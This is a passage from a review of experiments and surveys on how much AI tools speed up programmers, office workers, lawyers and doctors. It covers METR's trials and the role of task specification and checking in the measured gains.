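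A 3x speed gain means that tasks take 67% less time, compared with 18% less in the trial. Part of the gap could be because agents had improved in the meantime and the trial left out many of the tasks that suited AI best, but some of it is probably error. If the survey respondents overestimated by the same proportion as participants in the first trial, who thought they had saved time when they had lost it, the true speed gain would be about 2x, and the change in value would be between a slight loss and a 1.3x gain.

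Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, and people may judge big savings more accurately than small ones. But the respondents' memories of early 2025 look optimistic. The first trial was under way in March 2025, and METR notes that their estimate of 1.3x for that month is close to what the trial's participants believed at the time. It is therefore a poor match for what METR measured, although the survey covers different people and a wider range of work.

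METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of two others and had too little information about another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as more output than as more valuable output.

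METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they were more realistic because they knew about the earlier error, but they may also have overcorrected or have work that AI helps with less. The results may also be skewed because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have unusually strong views on AI. METR discarded ten responses with many signs of careless or contradictory answers, but this would not remove answers that were consistent but wrong.

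The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence that the benefits are real, partly because it used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the salaries and partly because most of the gain from a more productive employee goes to the employer.

### Other ways to measure the effect

Surveys were one of six methods that METR proposed after the second trial. Another was to study ordinary use, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) analyzed transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The true productivity gain is probably much smaller, because the transcripts cover only work that the staff chose to do with AI, some of which they might not have done otherwise.

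Code output is easier to measure than time saved, but harder to interpret. In the first trial, developers wrote more code with AI but also took longer. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) argues that this implies coding agents more than doubled what each researcher got done. He assumes that the code is as good as before and no more verbose, and notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

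In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 developers who had used the model with 8,908 who had stayed on Claude Opus 4.8. The share of the Fable 5 users' code changes that were accepted into projects within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when the model was available (interval −1.4 to +4.3).

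Hua had no record of the hours people worked, so the better model may still have saved time. The acceptance rate also had little room to rise, because it was already above 90%, and in a sample of about 2,000 changes, authors had approved 95% of their own work. All the developers had some AI model throughout, so the result can't show how they would have done without one.

METR's newest experiment, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published November 30, 2026), also compares two models. Every participant had eight hours of working time to speed up the same program, which trains an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI. METR also counted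 only active human time, so it didn't have to decide how to treat waiting.

The 1.8x comes on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already contributed, which the pilot did not measure, and it is based on one task with a clear numerical goal. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* recommends comparing each model with its successor, since people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI. But it warns that the results may overstate the gains, because AI companies have strong incentives to train models on valuable, easily graded work, and researchers need easily graded tasks for their experiments.

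Researchers can still assign set tasks and compare people working with and without AI, but some people may not finish. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) gave 50 product designers and 50 product managers three design tasks, with or without an AI tool made by their employer, Figma. Those with the tool took about 20% less time, but this counts only participants who completed the tasks. If the tool helped slower people finish, their long times would count only in the AI group, making the benefit look smaller than it was. If the tool led struggling people to give up, the benefit would look too large.

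*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) reports how many tasks people finished in a case study of four industrial robot programmers, each with at least seven years' experience. Over two days, the programmers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with an agent and 14 of 21 without one. They asked the agent to make even trivial changes, such as adding a comma, and it often regenerated large parts of the code and lost earlier progress. Because customer data was confidential, the agent used a freely downloadable model on the company's own server, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest agents of 2026.

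Even participants who agree to work without AI may use it anyway. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, a study of 54 computer science students, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) considered a ban on AI too hard to enforce, so they gave the control group a chatbot that offered only short, generic pieces of code. This makes cheating less tempting, but the study then measures an agent's advantage over a weak chatbot rather than over working without AI.

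METR's remaining proposals have similar trade-offs. It could assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who dislike giving up AI for half their work are even less likely to risk losing it for all of it. Such a trial would also need more participants, because developers differ so much. METR could instead test agents working alone, which requires no control group but leaves out the time people spend writing requests and checking the results.

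The last option is a shorter, more intensive trial with higher pay, which might persuade people to submit all their tasks and finish them. The cost would rise as AI improved, because the control group would still have to work without it. One developer avoided the kind of task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. At the original rate of $150 an hour, METR would pay $300 for such a task in the AI group and $3,000 in the control group.

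## Why did other programming experiments find speedups?

The slowdown METR measured in early 2025 contradicted three earlier sets of randomised trials, which had all found gains from AI. The earlier trials used tools from 2022 to 2024, so their percentages are out of date. Their designs still help to explain METR's result, because they differ from METR's in who did the work, who specified it and who decided it was finished.

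### The trials that found gains

In May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot's general release, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server, a program that returns a requested file or an error code (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They randomly chose who could use Copilot and timed each programmer until the code passed 12 tests that the researchers had written. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, or 56% less time (confidence interval 21% to 89%). The Copilot group therefore worked more than twice as fast, so the usual description, "56% faster", understates the result.

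In the summer of 2024, Google ran an experiment closer to office work. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, asked 96 Google engineers to add a message-logging service to ten files of code they had never seen. Half could use AI autocomplete, a paste command that adapts pasted code to its new place, and a box for requesting changes in plain English. The engineers with these tools averaged 96 minutes, and the rest averaged 114. After adjusting for seniority, coding hours and use of AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, but the interval around that estimate runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the true effect could be zero.

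Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, followed 4,867 developers in their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. Developers were randomly assigned access to Copilot, or earlier access to it. The main measure was the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review. Developers who took up Copilot completed an estimated 26% more per week. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the third company, but only Microsoft's was clearly above zero. Accenture also abandoned another trial after layoffs hit 42% of its participants. Including that trial lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

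All of these tools predate agents. In April and May 2025, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues ran what they call the first controlled study of developers using coding agents (*Code with Me or for Me?*, 2025). Twenty students, all regular Copilot users, worked for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with an agent called OpenHands, in random order. They solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Nobody worked without AI, so the study can't show whether either tool beats working by hand. METR's repeat trial compared using agents with working by hand, but its estimates are unreliable.

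| Trial | Who took part | Task | Who wrote the specification | How correctness was judged | Outcome measured | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 freelancers | Small web server | Researchers | 12 visible tests | Time to pass the tests | −56% |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 Google engineers | New service in unfamiliar code | Researchers and Google engineers | Tests | Time on the task | −21% |
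| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | 4,867 company developers | Their ordinary work | Developers and their employers | Review by colleagues | Pull requests per week | +26% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 20 students | Bug fixes, new features, data analysis | Researchers | Researchers checked the final code | Share of tasks correct | 60% with an agent, 25% with Copilot |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | 16 open-source developers | Their own projects' tasks | The developers | The project's own review | Time on the task | +19% |

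### What the experimenter supplied

Participants in the web server trial had almost nothing to specify themselves. Peng and colleagues put detailed instructions, including which error code to return when a file is missing, in a comment at the top of the file that participants had to edit. Copilot uses comments as context for its suggestions, so the instructions could also serve as the prompt. Checking took little effort too, because participants could submit as often as they liked and the 12 tests ran automatically each time. When S and R are both close to zero, the break-even success rate is also very low, so even a tool that usually fails is worth trying.

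The group without Copilot had the same instructions and tests, but this doesn't cancel out the Copilot group's advantage. Suppose a developer can fix a bug in a familiar project in 100 minutes by hand. With AI, the developer spends 20 minutes explaining the bug, 5 waiting, 20 checking and 70 fixing what the AI got wrong, or 115 in total. If an experimenter supplies a written explanation and a set of tests that together save 35 of the 40 minutes spent explaining and checking, the total falls to 80. A 15% slowdown becomes a 20% speedup with the same tool and the same person. The explanation hardly changes the time by hand, because the developer already understands the bug. The tests would save some time by hand as well, so the real shift should be smaller.

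Two other company trials fit this account. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment at ANZ Bank in which about 100 people solved assigned programming exercises 42% faster with Copilot. It also describes a trial that introduced Copilot to developers at a multinational company and found no statistically significant change in records of their activity. That trial had only 51 participants, though, so it could easily have missed a real gain.

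The Google trial is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The engineers there had written instructions and were finished when the tests passed, yet their speedup was 21%, compared with 56% for the freelancers, and may have been zero. They did have to update some of the test files themselves, so part of the checking was left to them. Still, a supplied specification and tests don't guarantee a large speedup, and something else must account for most of the gap.

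Cui and colleagues found a gain even though no experimenter had specified or tested anything, perhaps partly because autocomplete needs hardly any specification. Their main measure, the number of pull requests, also leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing them. At Microsoft, reviewers' approval rate rose by about 10% and comments per pull request rose by an estimated 23%, but the second estimate has a standard error of 28 percentage points, so it is unclear whether review became more work.

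METR's repeat also fits this explanation poorly. Developers still brought tasks from their own projects, yet the estimate for returning developers pointed to a speedup. If that estimate is roughly right, newer agents can save time even when experimenters don't supply the tasks.

### People, code and tools

Peng and colleagues found that less experienced programmers gained more from Copilot, although the evidence was borderline. Cui and colleagues found the same for junior staff and recent hires at Microsoft. Both findings fit METR's slowdown among experts, but the Google trial's results do not. Its participants had all worked at the company for at least a year, and the senior ones seemed to gain slightly more than the junior ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. So AI can apparently speed up experienced professionals, at least on code they don't know.

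Knowing the code may matter more than years of experience. METR's first participants knew their projects well, whereas Google's engineers had to learn the code before they could change anything. Having to learn the code increases H, the time it takes to do the task yourself, and makes delegation more attractive. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of this research, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture that AI saves time on new code and that the gains shrink or reverse on mature code. They add that none of the studies they reviewed was designed to test this.

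The complexity of the work alone seems a poor explanation for the contrast between the web server trial and METR's, although Lobentanzer (2026) attributes it to that in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants with Copilot took 14 minutes on an easy security task, while the control group took 26. On a harder task, which used the login standard OAuth, the Copilot group took 23 minutes and the control group took 62, and 91% of the Copilot group produced working code, compared with 45% of the control group. AI helped more with the harder task, perhaps because the difficulty lay in a public standard that was common in the model's training data. The maintainers in METR's trial, by contrast, often relied on tacit knowledge.

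Better tools can't explain why the early trials found gains and METR did not, because the freelancers had the weakest tool and the largest speedup. The comparison by Chen and colleagues is more informative about tools, since the same people did the same type of task with both an agent and Copilot. Correct solutions took 12.5 minutes of the user's time with the agent and 25.1 with Copilot. But the agent also ran for about 15 minutes, which brought its total to 27.9. It therefore saved time only for users who had other work to do while it ran, and one participant reported "just kind of sitting there".

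Those timings need some caution because, with 20 participants and a 25% success rate, the Copilot average comes from about five people. The study also counted the user's time only from when the agent stopped until it resumed after the next message. This left out any final check that led to no further message, although the time spent on such checks is among the most important to measure here. Participants typically pasted the researchers' task description into both tools, so the study provides little evidence about the effort of writing one.

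All four studies in the table that found gains had authors from a company with a stake in the tool. Random assignment limits how far this could bias the results, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing a task that suits its product. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of evaluating their own team's tools.

Comparing the web server trial with METR's can't settle which explanation is right, because the two differed in nearly every way. In the web server trial, freelancers new to the code used autocomplete, and their work only had to pass tests. In METR's, maintainers of the code used chat and early agents, and their work had to satisfy demanding reviewers. METR also paid by the hour, while the freelancers earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours, which gave them a strong incentive to stop as soon as the tests passed.

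### Why more output need not mean less time

The 21% from Google and the 26% from the company experiments measure different things, although Paradis and colleagues treat them as confirming each other. The Google trial measured how long developers took to complete a fixed task, while Cui and colleagues counted how many pull requests developers completed per week. A 26% increase in weekly pull requests implies 21% less time for each one (1 / 1.26 is 0.79) if hours worked and the size of each pull request stay the same, but either can change.

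A developer who codes for 20 hours a week, spends the other 20 on meetings and planning, and needs five hours per pull request completes four pull requests a week. If AI makes coding more pleasant but no quicker, and the developer moves five hours from planning to coding, the count rises 25% to five, though each pull request still takes five hours. Conversely, a developer who saves an hour on every task and spends it on planning will show no increase.

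Pull requests can also shrink. At Microsoft, the number of pull requests rose by an estimated 27%, while commits, the smaller saved changes that make them up, rose by only 18%. This implies about 7% fewer commits per pull request, but the estimates are too noisy to tell whether the change is real, and Cui and colleagues argue that a company's habits keep the size of pull requests fairly stable. Accenture's developers compiled their code 92% more often with Copilot, and the success rate of those compiles fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues suggest that some developers may have been accepting Copilot's code and compiling it to see whether it worked, which adds activity but not necessarily finished work.

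The choice of measure matters more now that agents produce more code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. After adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases, the versions meant for users. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the increase may reflect new projects that prompted them to adopt. That would not easily explain why releases increased so much less than lines of code.

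The measured gain also depends on whether a project already used AI tools. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) found that commits rose by 36% when a project's first AI tool was an agent, but by a statistically insignificant 3% in projects that already used AI code editors. The code became substantially more complex in both groups. Results are also hard to combine across studies because there are so many ways to measure productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 indicators across the research, of which a typical study uses five.

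Time to pass a test can also be a misleading measure if the code causes trouble later. To check for this, Borg and colleagues had programmers extend a web application, then randomly assigned other people to develop the resulting code further without AI. The second group took about as long whether or not the original programmer had used AI, and their code was of similar quality. On these small tasks, there was no sign that AI users had saved time by leaving more work for the next person. AI users took 30.7% less time in the first stage, but this doesn't establish how much time AI saved them, because it compares people who preferred to use AI with people who didn't.

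### A trial that varies the specification

To separate the effort of specifying a task from the other explanations, an experiment has to change the specification and keep everything else fixed. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, planned such an experiment for August 2026 and randomised 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm. Programmers had no AI, a weaker model, or a choice of models that included stronger ones. Staff without coding skills always had AI. Each person was to do seven tasks from a formal specification and seven from the transcript of an interview with a non-technical colleague, in random order. Hidden tests graded the code, and participants saw only how many tests their code had passed. Bennett and colleagues predicted that AI would help less when the requirements came as an interview. Their registry entry gives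 the design but no results.

Even if its result were clear, the trial would measure only part of the effort of specifying a task. The transcripts contain everything needed to pass the tests, so participants don't have to work out what the colleague forgot to mention, and they may be able to paste the whole interview into the AI. The researchers also removed tasks that the strongest model solved at the first attempt when given the formal specification. A good specification helps most on those tasks, so the trial could understate its value.

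## What have experiments in other professions found?

Lawyers and office workers can rarely check their work as quickly as a programmer can by running code. Researchers who study these professions therefore usually grade the work as well as time it, which helps show whether people who finished sooner also produced worse work.

In an early trial in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave university-educated professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and brief reports. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* that those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and that the quality of their work was 18% higher. According to the lecture notes *Innovation Economics #1*, people kept working for an average of only about three minutes after pasting in a large block of text, presumably from ChatGPT. That may be enough time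 to check a press release written for an experiment, but a company would probably want longer to check one it was about to publish.

### Office work

Consultants at Boston Consulting Group had more mixed results with GPT-4 in an experiment with 758 people, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. When the task was to come up with new products and write persuasively about them, those with AI worked 25% faster and the quality of their work was more than 40% higher, according to Fitzpatrick and colleagues. But on a business problem that combined figures with customer interviews, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports 19% fewer correct solutions with AI. The term "jagged frontier" refers to this pattern, in which AI helps with one task and hurts on another that looks about as hard.

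Fitzpatrick and colleagues found a similar split in an experiment with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Participants chose to work on either documents or data, and the researchers then randomly gave some of them a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The documents group answered questions about insurance companies' financial reports. Those with AI took 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for those without it, and their answers scored 17% higher. The data group answered questions about a large insurance dataset. AI saved them no measurable time, and those with it scored 32.3 out of 40, compared with 36.5 for those without it.

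The difficulty of checking answers might explain the split. Specification can't, because the researchers wrote the questions for both tasks. Someone who doubts an answer about a report can turn to the right page, but the surest way to check a total from a large dataset is to calculate it again. The results for individual questions fit this account. People with AI did well when the answer was in one section of the report and worse when they had to piece it together from the whole document. But the tool may have been worse at answering questions about the whole document. The data task was also a hard test for AI, because the group without it received a spreadsheet with ready-made pivot tables, which summarise data in a few clicks.

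Less skilled staff gained most from AI on the documents task, but the more skilled also benefited. Among people who had scored in the top half on an earlier, slightly easier test, scores fell less with AI (from 2.67 to 2.28) than without it (from 2.72 to 2.05).

These experiments used models that AI companies have since replaced. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent assistant on whole working days. Each participant took a job at a simulated company, where language models played the colleagues and work arrived by email and chat. The work was mostly routine, but participants had to know what they were allowed to decide, promise or share. In one task, a TV programming director has to rearrange a schedule without offering an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager agrees.

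In the main comparison, 21 business and finance professionals with five to ten years' experience worked through the same eight days in random order, four with the assistant and four without. The assistant ran on GPT-6 Astra and could handle their messages and calendars. They met 39.6% of the researchers' requirements without it and 59.6% with it, and 19 of the 21 people improved. The share of days on which they met every requirement rose from 6.2% to 24.4%.

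The study can't show how much time the assistant saved, because each simulated day ran on a fixed clock, eight times faster than real time, and the researchers paid extra for meeting requirements but not for speed. Anyone who saved time could use it to do the job better. In METR's first trial, by contrast, quality stayed fairly steady and the time changed.

The short time limit and unfamiliar company help explain why people scored so low without AI. They also overestimated their own scores by 27 percentage points on average, and those who gave themselves high scores had done no better than the rest.

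On the same eight tasks, GPT-6 Astra working alone met 70.0% of the requirements, more than people did with the assistant. But it met all of them in only 8.6% of its runs, while people with the assistant did so on 24.4% of their days. People may have caught the one mistake that would have left a requirement unmet. The comparison is rough, though, because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, and GPT-6 Astra was one of the four. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra beat people with the assistant on both measures, meeting 79.1% of the requirements overall and all of them in 54.0% of its runs.

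AI helps less with short tasks. At Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment, 63 employees did several writing tasks, and half of them could paste in text from the company's AI assistant. *Evaluation of Task Specific Productivity Improvements* (2024) reports that gains varied widely, but the improvement for writing an email was only 3.3%. This may be because telling the assistant what the email should say takes nearly as long as writing it.

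Experts may also have little to gain on tasks they can already do quickly. The 20% time saving in Figma's trial of design software came mostly from product managers, who saved time on the simpler tasks. Stewart and colleagues found that professional designers saved time only on the most complex task, and their overall saving was not statistically significant. A designer can presumably draw a simple screen about as quickly as they can describe it.

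AI even slowed some of the best customer-service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on a large randomised experiment there, in which an AI assistant shortened chats and raised customer ratings overall. But customers contacted the company again just as often, so there is little sign that the faster service solved more problems. The top performers, who handled several chats at once, spent longer away from each chat when they used AI. They also replied more slowly, and more of their customers contacted the company again soon afterwards.

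AI can also substitute for a colleague. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a trial at Procter & Gamble in which 776 professionals worked on new products, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. If they also took as long as the pairs, AI halved the human hours needed for work of the same quality.

### Law

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has worked on three randomised trials of AI in legal work, each with different colleagues. The first, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

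The second trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), tested newer tools on six tasks like those law firms give junior associates. The participants were 127 law students, according to BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*. For each task, students were randomly assigned to use Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before answering, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons through a problem first, or no AI. Both tools clearly improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, with gains of about 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview.

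If the quality of the work stayed the same, productivity gains of 34% to 140% would mean the students spent 25% to 58% less time on it. They may have saved less if part of the gain came from better work.

The third trial followed about 100 law students through several stages of an assignment. Those who used AI to bring together the source material finished sooner, and their work was 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. They also did better at the next stage, a legal analysis that everyone wrote without AI, perhaps because they already understood the material better.

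At the last stage, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. The researchers think AI sometimes replaced careful reasoning. Chance could also have contributed, because drafts that score unusually well tend to score lower when graded again. No comparison group revised without AI.

All three trials tested students, so they can't show how much AI helps experienced lawyers, who would work faster than students without it. One of the researchers behind the second trial writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often taken longer than doing the work directly, or made the result worse, especially when the lawyers are highly skilled. But the researcher thinks the evidence is now starting to favor lawyers who use AI.

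### Medicine

In breast screening, AI has saved time by reducing how many radiologists read each scan. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In a trial called MASAI, which began in 2021, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening or a system in which AI sorted the scans. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

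Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that screening found 29% more cancers. If workload means the number of readings, each scan needed an average of about 1.12 readings instead of two, so roughly one scan in eight went to a second radiologist. The saving could not have exceeded 50%, because at least one person still looked at every scan.

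*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results, which cover cancers diagnosed between a normal screening and the next one. Some of these are cancers that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). That difference, about 82 cases compared with 93, could easily be due to chance, though AusDoc's headline presents it as a 12% cut. The trial met its aim of showing that AI did not make the rate meaningfully worse. AI did not cause more false alarms either. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates, which means about 15 false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer.

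AI note-taking software listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note, which the doctor then has to review and correct. Lobentanzer describes a randomised trial at UCLA in which 238 physicians from 14 specialties used one of two products, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX, or worked as usual. Nabla reduced the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX reduced it by 1.7%, but the interval runs from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase. The two intervals overlap, so the trial does not establish that one product saves more time than the other.

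Doctors used the tools at about a third of appointments. If the whole 9.5% saving came from those appointments, Nabla reduced the time spent on notes for them by roughly 30%. But doctors may have chosen the appointments where they expected it to work well, so the saving might be smaller if they used it every time. They did not strongly agree that the AI's notes were at least as good as their own, and the notes occasionally contained clinically significant errors.

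Notes also take only a few minutes to write, so even a large percentage saving amounts to little time. In a separate study that compared DAX users with similar colleagues, without random assignment, time on records fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient. That saves about a quarter of an hour a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. But the doctors spent more time on records after hours, so some of the work may have moved to the evening. Microsoft had advertised an average saving of five minutes per appointment, which is nearly all the time these doctors had spent on records, but its figure covers more than writing notes.

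Like the programmers in METR's first trial, doctors may misjudge how much time AI saves them. In another study, 86.5% of 252 physicians believed that their documentation time had fallen, but they were no more likely to have saved time than the others.

### Does easy checking explain the savings?

None of these trials directly measured the effort of specifying the task or checking the result, so the second and third columns below are judgements based on what each task involved.

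| Work | What the person had to specify | How the person could check | Change in time | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms (Lund University) | Nothing | A radiologist read every scan anyway | −44% in reading workload | 29% more cancers found |
| Questions about reports (Fitzpatrick and colleagues) | Little, as researchers supplied the questions | Find the passage | −34% | +17% |
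| Questions about a dataset (Fitzpatrick and colleagues) | Little, as researchers supplied the questions | Repeat the calculation | No clear change | −12% |
| Legal synthesis (Minnesota Law) | Little, as researchers supplied the assignment | Compare with the sources | Faster | +50% to +70% |
| Medical notes, Nabla (Lobentanzer) | Nothing | Compare with memory of the visit | −9.5% | Occasional significant errors |
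| Medical notes, DAX (Lobentanzer) | Nothing | Compare with memory of the visit | −1.7%, possibly zero | Occasional significant errors |

The amount of specification hardly varies across these trials, because researchers have to give everyone the same task and so usually write most of the request themselves, as they did in the Copilot web server trial. Studies of medical notes are more informative because doctors don't have to write a request in ordinary practice either. The conversation with the patient provides most of what the software needs, yet the time saved across all appointments was small. AI can therefore save little time even on a task that needs almost no specification.

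The time needed to check the AI's work explains the results somewhat better. The central bank trial is the best comparison because both tasks used the same underlying model, and the AI saved no time on the one that was harder to check. Medical notes also fit this explanation, since closely reading a draft takes a good part of the few minutes a doctor would need to write the note.

Legal synthesis fits this pattern less well. A careful lawyer would check every claim against its source, which is slow, but the students still finished sooner with AI and did much better work. They may have checked only lightly, since no client was going to rely on the result. The task was also slow without AI because they had to learn the material first, as Google's engineers did with unfamiliar code.

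In the mammography study, the AI's risk score only determined whether a second radiologist would read the scan. Nobody had to verify the score, so the result didn't depend on easy checking. The saving was large because the old system required two readings of every scan, so a clinic that already used one radiologist per scan would save nothing from this kind of sorting.

The tools' ability could also explain much of the pattern. GPT-4o may have been bad at analysing data. If so, a better model would remove the disadvantage without making the answers easier to check. Workers' own reports suggest this too. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey, found that the largest reported time saving was in problem-solving and data analysis, at 11.8%, whereas the central bank trial found no saving on its data task. But people who report saving time may not know about the errors they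 missed.

The same survey found that workers with 20 more years of experience saved about two percentage points less time. In a field study of 5,172 customer-support agents, which Lobentanzer also reviews, AI raised productivity by 15% on average, but the most experienced agents gained less and the quality of their work sometimes fell. As with METR's programmers, experts may gain less because they are already quick without AI. This explanation doesn't apply to the radiologists in the mammography trial, because AI removed whole readings regardless of how quickly they worked.

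Working faster with AI can also leave people understanding less of their own work, which time and quality scores may not capture. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two novices used AI to complete an entire data analysis but could not explain how their model worked, while an expert who understood everything completed only an eighth of the task.

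## How much work is it to say what you want?

In the trials of office work and law, researchers wrote most of the requests, so participants rarely had to work out what to ask for. In ordinary work, the person delegating a task has to do that, and the request has to cover more than the goal. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers use agents and printed one request of about 220 words. The goal was to let users score an annotation from 1 to 4 by hovering over it and pressing a number key. The developer added context, such as which function handles keyboard shortcuts, and constraints, telling the agent to ignore one panel for now and do only the first of three steps.

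The request leaves out quality standards, such as whether the new code needs tests. It also leaves out what to do in cases the developer hadn't foreseen, such as when two annotations overlap under the cursor.

No one can list every such case in a request. Contracts have the same problem, and the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it therefore matters who has the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Someone using an agent can settle that in one sentence, for instance by telling it to stop and ask before it changes any other part of the program. The person then has to think about an unusual case only if it comes up.

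### Why experts pay more

Suppose a maintainer can fix a bug in 30 minutes and a newcomer would need three hours. If each spends 15 minutes writing the request, that is half the time the maintainer would need to fix the bug, but only 8% of the time the newcomer would need. The maintainer's request will probably also take longer to write because, like the developers in METR's first trial, a maintainer knows about constraints that nobody has written down. A newcomer who doesn't know about them spends no time explaining them, and may discover them later or never.

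Some of this tacit knowledge is hard to put into words. Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face without being able to say how. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *Sharp Tools*, a study of 19 Microsoft developers using an agent. One developer could tell that the agent's tests were failing from how long they were taking. Instead of explaining this, the developer worked on the problem by hand until the agent discovered the failure. *Sharp Tools* lists missing tacit knowledge as one of seven barriers to working with the agent. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, later called it the main barrier in that study, which is a stronger claim than the original makes.

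In the 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that documents can't fully convey programmers' theory of their program, meaning their understanding of why each part is as it is. He described a team that set out to extend another team's compiler. It had the code, full documentation and advice from the original programmers, but several of its proposals would have spoiled the design. The original programmers saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives.

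An expert may therefore quickly correct a bad solution even if they could not have stated in advance the rule it breaks. In Kumar and colleagues' study, developers gave the agent knowledge of the project in 49% of prompts that asked for new code and 65% of prompts that asked it to revise code. Those who had recently contributed most to a project supplied such knowledge more often than the rest.

An expert can make some requests shorter by naming the exact function to change, but finding that function may have been most of the job. One of the Microsoft developers said the hard part had been working out where the code should go, so it might have been "marginally faster to do it myself". If a two-hour task consists of 80 minutes of deciding and 40 minutes of typing, an AI that needs every decision in advance can save at most 40 minutes.

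### What happens when the request is shorter

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI cut the requests in an early version of the GDPval tasks to 42% of their original length on average. They left out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. The paper shows the size of the drop only in a chart.

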